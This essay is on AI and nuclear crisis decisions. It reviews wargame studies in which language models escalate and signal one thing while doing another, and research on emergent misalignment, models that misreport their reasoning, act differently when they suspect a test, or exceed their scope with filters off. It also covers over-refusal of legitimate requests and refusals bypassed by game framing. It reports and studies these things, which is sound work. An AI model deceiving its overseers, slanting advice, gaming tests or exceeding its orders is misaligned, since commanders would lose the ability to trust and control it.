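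It is not certain that the officers in the bunker would have launched. Thompson (2009), a journalist who investigated Perimeter, asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, what he would have done alone in the bunker. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." An officer who believed that his country was already gone might have followed his checklist, or might have seen no point in killing millions more. There was less risk that leaders would change their minds and call off the launch, because the system transferred authority only after it had lost contact with them.

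Perimeter had a more basic defect as a threat. The Soviet Union did not announce it, and it could not have influenced American leaders who did not know about it. Experts on the Russian military began publishing articles about it only in the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

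The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant for the Soviet leaders themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson, who reports that two of his sources, including Yarynich, said the system was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. If warned of an American attack, they could turn it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and they died. They therefore had less reason to fire on a warning that might be false. Only the Soviet leadership had to believe in the system for this to work.

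In 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build a dead hand. Field (2019) summarizes their case in *Strangelove redux*. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president less time to respond, so an adversary might think it could destroy American command before anyone ordered retaliation. An AI with responses chosen in advance could detect an attack and direct the reply fast enough that the adversary could no longer expect to prevent it. Unlike Perimeter, the AI would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack and would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

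The main attraction of an automatic launch system is that strikes would follow even if part of the command system failed. Nathan Orlando, whose *Survival* article is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, grants this but opposes the idea because people have repeatedly caught errors that an automatic system might have acted on. A system that launches on its own assessment would need to avoid every such error. In October 1960, for example, a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% probability. Its signals had bounced off the Moon rising over Norway, and the station corrected the report before anyone told the president.

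Horowitz also told Field that developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated data, because countries have never exchanged nuclear missiles. He argued then, and still does, that a secure second-strike capability makes speed less important. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike comes only after a first. That is a reason to want better deterrence, but it is not obvious that automation would provide it. Adversaries already have good reason to believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on it. Automation would add most to threats that a government would not otherwise carry out, such as Putin's threat over Estonia, and Lowther and McGiffin did not propose it for those.

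ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. American policy has so far moved away from Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* reports that the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI in planning and intelligence.

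Schwartz and Horowitz would go further and ban automated nuclear launch by treaty, although they concede that verifying compliance might be impossible. A government could secretly automate after promising human control, or claim to have automated while keeping an officer in the bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz still think a formal commitment would help, because a government caught breaking it would face worse consequences.

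## What simulated crises show

To study whether an AI would carry out a threat if the decision were its own, researchers have put commercial language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded their choices. Survey experiments cannot show what an AI would do, because they measure how people respond to an automated threat.

Two studies from 2024 began this work. Rivera and colleagues ran five models through a simulated 14-day crisis among eight nations, and every model escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones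 in the Fog of War* (2025) later adapted the Rivera design to look for legal and moral harm.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed simulation for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In three of the games, a model played against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signaled its intentions, and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

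The models chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. They saw a description of each action but not the number the game used to score it. A return to pre-crisis positions counted as 0, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and strategic nuclear war as 1,000. Nine games were open-ended with a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

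| Model | Open-ended games won against other models | Deadline games won against other models | Share of its games in which it reached 450 or more | Share in which it reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% (by accident) |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. Claude inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

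When little was at stake, Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time. But 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt.

Threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after fewer than one in five of those at 450 or above. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even though the smallest was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

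Accidents added to the escalation. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only that model. This happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended.

How often the models used nuclear weapons is less clear. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of games, and that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95%. The breakdown by model supports the signaling figure, since only GPT-5.2 failed to signal, and it did so once. The tactical use figure counts every action at 450 or above, including threats against cities at 850 and 950. It may overstate actual use, but probably not by much, because Payne reports only three such threats in games where neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon.

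### How the rules favored escalation

Aggression helped models win these games partly because of how Payne scored them. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that held back while its opponent escalated automatically lost territory. A lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear strikes used up both sides' forces, but the damage did not otherwise count against the winner, whereas a real state that won territory this way would also have to deal with the destruction.

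The games also left out the settlement at the center of the bargaining model. Play ended when one side won enough territory or surrendered, when the turns ran out, or when both sides chose all-out nuclear war. A concession could not secure peace, so it is less surprising that no AI model made one. In the bargaining model's base case, an aggressive delegate benefits its state because the adversary gives something up to avoid a war. Claude's victories do not show this effect, since its opponents usually kept escalating and it won by outscoring them.

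The models' role descriptions also encouraged escalation. One leader, Premier Beta, had a high tolerance for risk and a reputation for unpredictability, while the other, President Alpha, was cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk. When Gemini played Beta, it called its unpredictability a tool, but this may reflect the briefing as much as the model. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. But the scenarios also encouraged escalation whichever leader a model played. In one, the models read that the state would lose its allies if it backed down, and in another, that the side that struck first would probably survive.

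The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2's 0-4 record comes from three games against Claude and one against Gemini. Claude's game against itself ended on turn 7 with a threat against cities, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. This difference fits the argument that two aggressive delegates leave little room for error, but it comes from one game per model, in different scenarios. Newer versions have replaced all three models.

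### The threshold hypothesis

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. If raters dislike aggressive answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation even in a game where escalation wins.

A deadline changed what GPT-5.2 did, which should not have happened if the model had learned an outright prohibition. Payne therefore proposes that the training sets a high threshold, which the model crosses under enough pressure. This amounts to a finite penalty on escalation, which a large enough gain can override. In a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike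 and won.

Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint. It described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and never chose strategic nuclear war. It reached that level twice because the accident rule raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

Payne could not test the hypothesis because he had no access to OpenAI's training. He accepts that other differences between the models might explain the pattern. He also built the deadlines into the scenarios instead of varying them separately. The games with deadlines included those about a first strike and regime survival, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to higher stakes.

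In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied only the deadline. Two AI players chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. When the players did not know how many periods there would be, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew there would be exactly ten, all 80 games did.

Chupilkin attributes this to backward induction. In the last period, a player has no future cooperation to lose by attacking. Each player can foresee this, so holding back in the period before would not preserve cooperation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This explanation does not depend on a safety threshold. The effect appeared in models from three companies.

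This does not fully explain GPT-5.2's behavior, though. Payne's open-ended games also had a last turn, which the models knew about. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory but reached turn 40 without a late escalation.

The Rivera study gives some support for the role of RLHF. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models and was the only one without RLHF. But a base model is also worse at following instructions, so the comparison does not isolate its tendency to escalate. Claude and Gemini also went through safety training, and neither showed GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games. If the hypothesis is right, restraint must depend on how a company trains its model, not just on whether the model had safety training.

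### GPT-5.2 in other experiments

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results from each other. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last of ten rounds of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test, even when Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway.

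This result counts against the idea that GPT-5.2 abandons restraint only when it faces defeat, and against the idea that it has a firm barrier to choosing the most extreme option. However, the prompt described an academic game, did not mention casualties and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. If the model treated the exercise as a puzzle, the most extreme option was the obvious solution.

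*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to real policy. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models recommended a course of action for a named state. Each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

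In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Some prompts added that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. With these additions, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often. Payne saw a far larger change under deadlines, but each escalation scenario was a single question with no opponent, deadline or winner.

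Gemini 3.1 Pro varied just as widely. It launched in every English run of two of Touchent's three scenarios, but chose nuclear use only 1.9% of the time in the benchmark, the highest rate of any model there. In Payne's earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models showed even more restraint, choosing to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions across three crisis scenarios in English. Because results differ this much between tests, a government could not treat a model's escalation rate in one test as a measure of the model's aversion to war.

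*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in US graduate programs, using the same briefings and options for both. The severity of the chosen actions rose between the first and second rounds for every model and for the students, so some escalation may be a normal response to a worsening scenario. The models matched the students' choices in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions but only 16% to 33% of second-round ones. A model that seems to share human judgment at the start of a crisis may therefore depart from it later, though students are an imperfect stand-in for experienced officials.

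The models in that study explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, even as the choices became more severe. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) also noticed, in a small set of experiments he calls anecdotal, that models that recognized the risk of escalation could still escalate through moves and countermoves. A model's statements about de-escalation are therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

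### Changing behavior without changing the model

Touchent translated the same prompt into Japanese, French and Portuguese. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, but five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

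A follow-up test suggested that the language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt did not. Even in English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where it used moral language, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent notes that this does not show that the moral language caused the restraint.

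Elbaum and Panter tested ways to reduce escalation. They reran part of the Rivera wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each nation's actions from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. In one version, they told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. A similar instruction to balance objectives against the risk of a bad reaction cut the score by 28%. A short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

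Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48%. This suggests that some of the extreme actions came from randomness in the output rather than a consistent preference for escalation.

The benchmark supports this. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, was also the least consistent. 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it sometimes chose something else. This inconsistency would make it a poor aggressive delegate, because an adversary would have less reason to expect a low offer to lead to war.

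Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested only one small model in one wargame. If fewer than 50 words can make a model more restrained, an operator could probably undo that restraint just as easily. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so their study doesn't show what a state loses in bargaining when it acts with restraint.

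### Why the studies do not separate preferences from safeguards

The language test and the new instructions both changed how far a model escalated, without retraining it or giving it new actions. A change in behavior alone therefore does not show that a model has acquired more aggressive preferences or lost a safeguard.

The differences between models are just as hard to interpret. In Payne's games, every player could choose any action, including all-out nuclear war, and no player had rules of engagement or needed approval, so different external limits can't explain why Claude escalated more than GPT-5.2 in open-ended games. But the two models may have differed in how they ranked outcomes, what their training made them reluctant to do, or what they expected to happen. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next actions by an average of 43 points. Some of its restraint may have come from expecting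 restraint in return, and better forecasts would correct that expectation without changing its preferences.

A model may also choose aggressively because of the role it is given. When Jensen and colleagues made North Korea the decision-maker, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the United States in the same situations. In a sample the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have been predicting, at least in part, what each state would do. An aggressive answer for North Korea reflects the model's picture of that country, and may be weak evidence of how the model would rank outcomes on behalf of its own state.

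Touchent's experiment gives the clearest hint that refusals and preferences are separate. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. All nine models then took part. In the English runs in which Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet still declined to launch 60% of the time, while GPT-5.2 always launched. The game framing stopped Claude's refusals to answer but did not remove its reluctance to launch. However, Touchent used this framing throughout and did not compare it with a version in which the refusals were still active.

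*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) more directly removed the refusals of a model tuned for military use, but its main results concern how often the model answers soldiers' questions and how well it does other military tasks. None of the crisis studies described here retrained a model to value harsher outcomes or compared the same model with and without its safeguards.

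An experiment that did both would compare one model with two altered versions of it. Researchers would train one version to give less weight to the losses of war. They would remove the other's refusals or loosen its rules of engagement without changing its goals. All three models would face the same opponents with the same information. The score would subtract the damage of war, the rules would allow a settlement, and the researchers would vary deadlines separately from the stakes. As with the 0.4 offer and the stray aircraft, any difference that remained when all three had the same permitted actions would point to a change in preferences. Payne proposes part of this as future work when he asks whether prompting or further training can change the preferences he observed. He reports that some of the work he proposes has already begun.

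## How each kind departs from cautious human judgment

A model that escalates in a simulated crisis may give too little weight to the harm of war, or it may have misinterpreted its opponent's actions. A cautious human tries to avoid both mistakes by giving heavy weight to the harm of an unwarranted attack and by waiting when the evidence is weak.

Stanislav Petrov exercised cautious judgment in the best-known false alarm of the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning center near Moscow, could not launch anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than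 five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected no missiles. He later called his decision a 50-50 guess at best. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a warning system reports an attack, and a government must decide whether to strike before any missile lands. Let q be the probability that the attack is real. Striking a real attacker gains the government B compared with waiting, for example because it destroys missiles that are still on the ground. (B is a benefit here, not the adversary of the earlier examples.) Striking on a false alarm loses L, because it starts a war that nobody wanted. On average, striking is better than waiting if

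qB > (1 - q)L

which is the same as

q > L/(L + B)

If the gain from a correct strike (B) is 1 and the loss from a mistaken one (L) is 99, the government should strike only when it is more than 99% sure. An AI with aggressive preferences that sets L at 9 will strike when it is more than 90% sure. When it is 95% sure, it expects a strike to gain 0.5 on average, but by the government's values the strike loses 4 on average. The AI can make this choice even when it has judged the evidence correctly.

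Raising B, the value of hitting a real attacker, has the same effect as lowering L. An AI that sets B at 11 instead of 1 also strikes when it is 90% sure of an attack. A faithful AI would do the same if it served a government whose missiles would not survive an enemy first strike, because that government would lose a great deal by waiting. A 90% threshold therefore indicates aggressive preferences only if the state's own threshold is higher.

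An AI that has lost only its safeguards keeps the 99% threshold, so the danger comes from errors in its estimate of q. Suppose the rules once required a second sensor to confirm an attack, but someone dropped this requirement to save time. The AI now strikes whenever its estimate passes 99%, even if the estimate is badly wrong.

An AI could greatly overestimate the chance of an attack if it ignores how rare attacks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on 1 night in 1,000 during a very tense period. The state's satellites detect every real attack and give a false alarm on 1 peaceful night in 200. Over 100,000 such nights, there would be 100 real attacks and about 500 false alarms, so a satellite alarm alone means only a 17% chance of an attack. The AI may instead calculate the chance as 99.5%, from the false alarm rate alone.

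| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance that it is real | How often this happens on peaceful nights | AI with the state's values and accurate estimates | Aggressive AI with accurate estimates | Overconfident AI with the state's values and no confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 17% | 1 in 200 | Waits | Waits | Strikes |
| Satellites and radar | 98% | 1 in 40,000 | Waits | Strikes | Strikes |
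| All three | 99.99% | 1 in 8 million | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |

On peaceful nights, the overconfident AI strikes 200 times as often as the aggressive one. Restoring the confirmation rule would reduce the overconfident AI's strike rate to 1 night in 40,000, provided the sensors err independently. If the satellites and the radar feed the same faulty software, a second alarm adds little evidence and the rule gives much less protection.

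Petrov's estimate of 50% was below both thresholds, so an AI that shared it would have waited even with L at 9. An AI that took the computer's rating at face value might have recommended a strike with L at 9 or at 99. In 1960, the Greenland radar reported 99.9%, which was also above the more cautious threshold. In both incidents, people avoided a disaster because they doubted the warning system's estimate. A greater aversion to war would not have been enough without that doubt.

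### Training that teaches the wrong lesson

A state that wants an AI to set L at 9 has to train it on examples or rewards, because it cannot enter the number directly. The AI may then learn something else. In goal misgeneralization, for example, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge.

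Suppose a defense ministry trains an AI on simulated border disputes in which the adversary always backs down after a show of force. The ministry wants the AI to escalate when escalation will win a concession. But an AI that has learned to escalate in every dispute would earn the same rewards in training. The difference would appear only when it met an adversary who did not back down. CNAS suggests a similar risk, in which a system trained for tactical success disregards strategic stability.

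Training on a narrow task can also change behavior far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

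When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the model did not become hostile elsewhere. One explanation is that when the code was flawed for no stated reason, the model learned from the flaws what sort of assistant it was supposed to be. If so, a ministry that trains its AI on harsh decisions without giving reasons for them may get an AI that is harsh toward its own side as well.

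Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It granted many more of those requests than the insecure-code model, which refused most of them, but it seldom gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. This is some of the best evidence that a model's willingness to obey and its apparent values can change separately, though neither model had to make a military decision.

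*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by retraining models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and the retrained models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring an affected model back to normal. Even badly affected models answer most questions normally, and some models barely change.

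None of these studies trained a model to be more willing to go to war, so the size of the effect in a military AI is unknown. A state that wants only a slightly more aggressive AI should still test it on matters unrelated to war, such as whether it reports its mistakes to its operators.

Rewards can go wrong in a similar way. CNAS describes research in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. The effect was smaller when developers told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, which fits the result with the security class. This remedy would be strange for a military, which would have to tell an AI that cheating is fine in exercises but not when deployed.

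### Slanted advice

An aggressive AI can do harm even if it only advises. Suppose the AI that sets L at 9 correctly estimates a 95% chance of attack and reports to a general who will strike only above 99%. If the AI reports 95%, the general will wait. The AI prefers a strike, so it has a reason to report more than 99%. It could also cite the satellites and radar but omit a recent maintenance report on both. An AI that shares the general's values has no such reason, because it would want the same decision as the general given the same evidence.

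Slanted advice does damage even when nobody acts on it, because a general who suspects a slant and discounts the AI's reports will also be slower to believe an accurate warning.

Language models sometimes misreport what they know. CNAS cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5, in conversations typical of real use, sometimes made claims that its written reasoning contradicted. It invented facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it had not done. An officer therefore cannot assume that a model's summary matches its reasoning, although the finding does not show that a model would distort a warning to bring about a war.

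### When greater capability makes things worse

If a system makes mistakes because it is not capable enough, improving it should help. CNAS points out that this may not work for a system with the wrong goal. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong targets will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. It may also pursue the wrong goal over many steps and resist correction, whereas the errors of a merely unreliable system are more likely to be scattered.

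Better forecasting would make even the aggressive AI safer in a false alarm, because it would less often be between 90% and 99% sure. With perfect knowledge, it would never strike on a false alarm, but it would still reject the offer of 0.4 that its state would have accepted. Greater skill at planning, persuasion or hacking would let it act further on its preferences before anyone noticed.

Better forecasting has almost no downside for an AI that shares its state's values and has lost its safeguards. As its estimates improve, it needs less protection from bad ones. This is the strongest technical argument for relaxing safeguards over time, but it holds only if the state knows that the AI's values are right.

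Exercises may not show a ministry its AI's threshold in real use, because the AI may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

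CNAS also gives reasons to expect more trouble in military than in civilian use. War produces situations absent from training, and adversaries deliberately create more of them. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help with violence. The model has to learn to do these things only when authorized, which is harder than learning never to do them.

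### What refusals and rules catch

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can play a similar role, and it does not fear punishment for disobedience.

Current evidence suggests that models are good at refusing unlawful requests when the illegality is obvious. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 322 requests for help breaking the customary laws of war, such as by disguising fighters as civilians. They wrote the requests based on 161 rules compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The models refused between 88.8% (Mistral Large) and 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the requests.

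The models did worse when the request looked like a technical task. One prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a function to launch a missile. The models objected, but some still returned part of the code. This weakness is serious because a commander giving an unlawful order is more likely to send coordinates and a weapon type than to announce a war crime. Mavi and colleagues used three language models to judge which answers counted as refusals, though they checked some by hand.

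A refusal can also catch a mistake. If an officer mistypes a coordinate and the AI sees that the new target is a clinic, a refusal gives the officer a chance to notice the error. Without that safeguard, an AI with the state's values might still object, but only if it recognized the clinic and understood that nobody meant to hit it.

Rules also carry what experienced people know but have not written down. In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members, as CNAS recounts. A rule that crews must check an aircraft's identity by a second method can preserve the lesson of such accidents even if it does not mention them. An engineer who sees only that the rule adds a 20-second delay may remove it, and the rest of the AI's training may not teach it how often friendly aircraft look hostile.

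Knowing the written rules only partly substitutes for cautious human judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the US law of war manual, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. In one question, an attack on a valuable target would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

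Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, so even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong on a test where the right answer was on the page. The models were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality under uncertainty. Johns and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model ready to act alone, since the test had no deception, unreliable sensors or long chains of decisions. Three families of models wrote the questions they were later tested on, although people checked every question against the source text.

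### The case against refusals

The best argument for removing refusals is that many have little to do with law or caution. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, asked US Army veterans to write 221 queries that soldiers commonly have but that a model might treat as unsafe. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, the company reports that general-purpose models refused 25.8% to 98.2% of them. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Removing refusals from the company's own military model raised the share of queries it answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by a relative 2% on average.

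Soldiers may need to understand a terrorist tactic to defend against it, and a model that refuses to discuss it puts them at risk. Such failures may help explain why governments press vendors for models that refuse less. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in the result. Its veterans also chose queries they expected models to refuse, so the refusal rates do not describe ordinary military work. But a 95% refusal rate on legitimate questions is still a problem, even if such questions are a small share of the total.

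The models in *ARMOR 2025* rarely refused, with a highest rate of 1.7%. Johns and colleagues had reviewed their questions to avoid violence that might trigger a refusal, and they asked about rules rather than how to do something dangerous. The contrast shows how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. Even so, a few models refused questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

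In the false-alarm calculation, a cautious decision-maker waits when the probability of a real attack is 50% and strikes when it is 99.9%. A model that reacts to the word "engage" refuses in both cases, so its refusals are not cautious in this sense. It leaves a human to decide without help, and if the attack is real, the state loses B.

EdgeRunner measured whether a model answered legitimate questions. A buyer cannot tell from a higher answer rate whether the altered model would still refuse to help target a hospital. Any military that removes a model's refusals should test it on both lawful and unlawful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the lawful ones.

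There may also be ways to reduce unnecessary refusals without removing the useful ones. Mavi and colleagues gave models a general instruction that listed what the laws of war forbid and require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refused every unlawful prompt, then answered 94.4% of harmless prompts, up from 65.5%. It also gave far more explanation when it refused unlawful prompts. This result comes from one model, and the instruction did not help every model equally, but it suggests that some refusals come from a model's uncertainty about what is allowed. Johns and colleagues propose having a separate program check a model's answers against military rules and send doubtful cases to a human.

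### Whether an unrestrained AI keeps to its orders

Removing a safeguard that makes an AI refuse lawful questions makes the AI more obedient, because it no longer puts its vendor's objections above its commander's instructions. Supporters of removing safeguards can point to this, but removing rules about where and when the AI may act can make it less obedient.

An AI that shares the state's values may still disobey its officers if no rule confines it to the ordered target. Suppose a commander orders such an AI to disable the radar at an airfield. The AI calculates that shutting down the regional power station would disable the radar more reliably, so it does that instead. If its forecast is right, the state may be better off, but the commander did not order an attack on the power station and may not know that it is under way.

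A real model may also not share the state's aims to begin with. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the classifiers meant to block such activity switched off, completed supply-chain attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions no comparison with the classifiers on. Switching off a filter does not give a model new aims, so the model probably already tended to exceed its instructions, and the filter would probably have blocked or hidden many of the results.

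An unrestrained AI that still shares its state's values is a best case. A state that has only seen its model behind a filter may not know what the model would do without one, and removing the filter could reveal preferences that nobody intended. Testing the unfiltered model in simulation first would be reasonable, although the model may recognize the simulation. The Institute considers that possibility the main limitation of its own test.

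### Human approval as a remedy

Requiring a human to approve each strike could help with both problems. An officer who applied the state's 99% threshold would stop the aggressive AI from striking at 95%, as long as the AI reported its estimate honestly. An officer who checked the radar would stop the overconfident AI from acting on a satellite alarm alone. The usual worry is that officers will trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. Until recently there was little evidence on how strongly it affects people with military training.

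In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The cadets were compared with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

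In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. So the cadets resisted most bad advice, a better result than many critics of human approval would expect.

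The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4% of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice, compared with 45.1% for the public. The cadets' figure is hard to interpret because it may include many cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. It is supposed to cover only advice that contradicted a cadet's first answer, but the 516 trials are about as many as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice.

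Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A habit of distrusting computers would not have helped that crew, even though Petrov was right to distrust his.

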